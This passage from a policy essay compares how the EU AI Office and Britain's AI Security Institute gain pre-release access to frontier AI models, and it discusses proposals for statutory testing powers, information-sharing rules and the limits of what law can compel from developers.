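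As of early December 2026, there is no record of the Commission using Article 92, issuing a corrective order or imposing a fine. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In an open letter two months later, three campaign groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

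The EU AI Office has little capacity to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July, and the New York Times article put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical specialists. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can hire outsiders, as it has done with METR, but it is still in much the same position as Milgrom's overloaded buyer.

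The AI Office also needs leaders who want it to use its powers of access. The New York Times reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because acting alone might harm the EU economically and geopolitically. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. The AI Office works on AI innovation as well as enforcement, so the EU has given strong legal powers to a body with little insulation from the promotion of AI. Its slow start is therefore poor evidence about what an insulated body could do with the same powers.

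### A later look at Mythos

The EU got access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model, Mythos 5, later than Britain did, and through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model after negotiations between Brussels and the company. Britain's AISI had tested it by June, before its release. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the talks lasted five months, which would mean they began in April, when AISI tested the first Mythos model.

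The gap was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on which the EU was at most about ten days behind. BDM reports that ENISA was also testing that model, which AISI had tested in the week of its release at the start of September.

The Mythos comparison favours AISI, but it does not isolate the effect of legal power. For nearly four of the five months, the Commission could not enforce the Act, and ENISA has no powers of its own under Article 92. Anthropic gave access about five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. American policy may have mattered more, because the US government was then deciding who could use Anthropic's newest models. No public record shows the AI Office itself receiving either model.

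The episode does show that in the first weeks of the EU's new regime, AISI had more of what a tester needs than the EU did, despite having no legal power. AISI had spent three years building a skilled team and a working relationship, and a new law could not immediately remove that lead.

### "Capability, not statute"

Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in the technology department, made much the same case to MPs on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because of a law. He added that Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test unreleased models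 from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had achieved this through "capability, not statute". He did not rule out legislation, but wanted anyone proposing a change to show that it would produce a better outcome.

His first point was accurate, though the EU's powers would not take effect for another 25 days. The second explains why developers value AISI's tests, but a law would not make the testers less capable. The argument counts against legislation only if a legal right would damage the cooperation AISI already has. Narayan himself called AISI's access "very tenuous", and Anthropic soon proved him right by withholding Mythos 5.1 in September, even though AISI's capability had not fallen sharply over the summer.

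Maynard also questioned the quality of the access. He pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. But even if the tests were otherwise thorough, testers who cannot verify a model's final configuration cannot vouch for its safeguards, and a developer that sets the timetable can limit what testers find without refusing them access.

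### Ten gaps

The committee, by then renamed, opened a longer inquiry in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and described how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

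In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. The UK has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release. Nobody has to prove that a model is safe before launching it, or report an incident afterwards. The MPs also found too little protection for whistleblowers and too little control over how developers use models internally before release.

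Access and verification are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. A law could give AISI access to a model, but AISI might still be unable to check the company's claims about how it trained the model or what safeguards it will add later. METR was in the opposite position at Anthropic, where it had good access to internal evidence but no legal right to it.

The MPs recommended that the government publish a strategy combining five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They thought none would be enough by itself. They also wanted to protect and strengthen the existing voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which they said had made AISI's work possible.

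The committee also thought Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of testing AI systems and vouching for them. This would give ministers a commercial reason to support good testing, but it could also bring back the conflict of interest that insulation is meant to remove, since developers would be among the industry's main customers.

### The government's position

Parliament had been pressing ministers for months. On 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. Ten days later, another committee called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

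Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less interested in legislation at the Labour conference soon afterwards, where Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also concerns models built in Britain, while AISI mostly tests models built in America.

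In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) accepted that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. He announced stronger cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider how the already planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. None of these measures included a right to access models. Burnham's four principles of 30 November did not include such a right for AISI either, so Britain still had the voluntary system at the start of December and had not decided what would replace it.

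### Would regulatory power destroy trust?

The best-known argument for keeping AISI away from enforcement came from a 2024 Tony Blair Institute paper, which drew on people from industry, universities and civil society. It recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing but giving it no regulatory role. It argued that industry works with AISI because it is a respected technical body, comparable to NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and that turning it into a regulator would undermine that position. The paper supported binding duties on the largest developers, but recommended that another body enforce them.

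If AISI could fine a developer, the developer's engineers would have to assume that any doubt they shared with AISI might become evidence. The company would bring lawyers to meetings and hand over only what the law required. It would have the same reason for caution if AISI passed its findings to an enforcer instead of issuing fines itself.

The paper gives little direct evidence that this would happen, and the American case counts against the strong version of the claim. Developers kept giving their models to CAISI after its parent department had imposed export controls on Anthropic. But developers cannot easily leave the United States, and Britain has much less power over them. American pressure may also have preserved access but made engineers less frank, a change outsiders would not see.

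The comparison is also weak because it assumes voluntary access is generous. Developers have refused to give AISI their model weights, apparently told it little about training, and sometimes given it less time than it needed. Legally required access would be worse than this only if Parliament set the minimum low. A law that set a reasonable testing period and required developers to provide the final version of a model could give AISI more than it now gets from a cooperative developer in a hurry.

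Ritchie accepts that a regulator could make companies more guarded with AISI, and proposes two separate bodies with strict limits on what they can tell each other. He argues that financial services dealt with a similar problem decades ago, and that AISI already keeps developers' secrets from existing regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. He worries more about relying on companies' goodwill, because testing may bring them more trouble than benefit as models become more dangerous. For example, if AISI warns a developer about a new risk and the developer launches anyway, the warning could help somebody sue the developer for negligence. A voluntary system might therefore fail with the models that most need testing.

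Ritchie and the Tony Blair Institute both favour two separate bodies, but they disagree about how much information AISI should share with regulators. The institute wanted AISI to share relevant information with sector regulators so that they could hold developers to their commitments. Ritchie wants tight limits on sharing so that developers keep talking to AISI. Sharing more would make AISI more like part of the regulator, but if it shared nothing, it could know that a model was dangerous and be unable to tell the only people with the power to stop it.

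A workable rule would probably depend on how serious the finding is. AISI could keep engineers' informal remarks and minor weaknesses confidential, but have a duty to report anything above a published danger threshold. Developers already accept something similar. Narayan told MPs that AISI shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, and this has not stopped developers from cooperating. Those agencies do not license or fine AI companies, however, so developers would still find it harder to trust AISI if it shared findings with a regulator.

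The regulator could also keep its power to demand access in reserve. AISI would ask for a model in the usual way, and the regulator would issue a formal demand only if the developer refused or stalled. This resembles the EU's sequence, which begins with dialogue, and the repeated dealings that Ayres and Braithwaite described. It would also make a refusal more visible and so more damaging to the developer. But every friendly request would carry an implicit threat, and some engineers might respond as if it were a demand.

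### What a law cannot order

Any statute would first have to define what must be tested. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a law could require tests of the bare model or of an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. The choice matters because the summer's incidents involved agents that could act on real systems. If the law covered only bare models, a developer could comply fully without showing testers how the finished product behaves.

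Even a well-drafted law can compel some kinds of help much more easily than others.

| What testers need | What a law can require | What still depends on willing engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Access by a fixed date | Help in getting its best performance |
| The right version | Confirmation that the tested version is the one on sale | A warning that a late change matters |
| Enough time | A minimum testing period | Early notice that the launch date is moving |
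| Records | Documents, with fines for false or missing ones | Advice on which few pages to read |
| Staff's doubts | Reports of incidents and known hazards, and protection for whistleblowers | A hunch that nobody has written down |

The first four rows matter most when a developer is reluctant, because testers need the model to run any tests. The help in the right-hand column matters more when the testers are few or inexperienced. Losing developers' goodwill would therefore harm the AI Office more than it would harm AISI.

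Laws can also change what companies must disclose. The American aviation reforms of 2020 required Boeing to disclose some information that its engineers had kept to themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, suggests a similar approach for AI. She argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these judgements as decisions. Her proposed public taxonomy would make those choices visible without dictating them. For example, an inspector who knew that a company had stopped testing after three days could at least start by examining that decision.

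Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further and putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Inspectors would hear doubts that staff never write down, as METR's staff may do at Anthropic, and the company could not send them away over an awkward finding. But they would also work every day alongside the people they were judging, which is how nuclear and aviation regulators came to share some of their industries' assumptions. Rotating the inspectors would reduce that risk, but it would take more specialists than the AI Office has.
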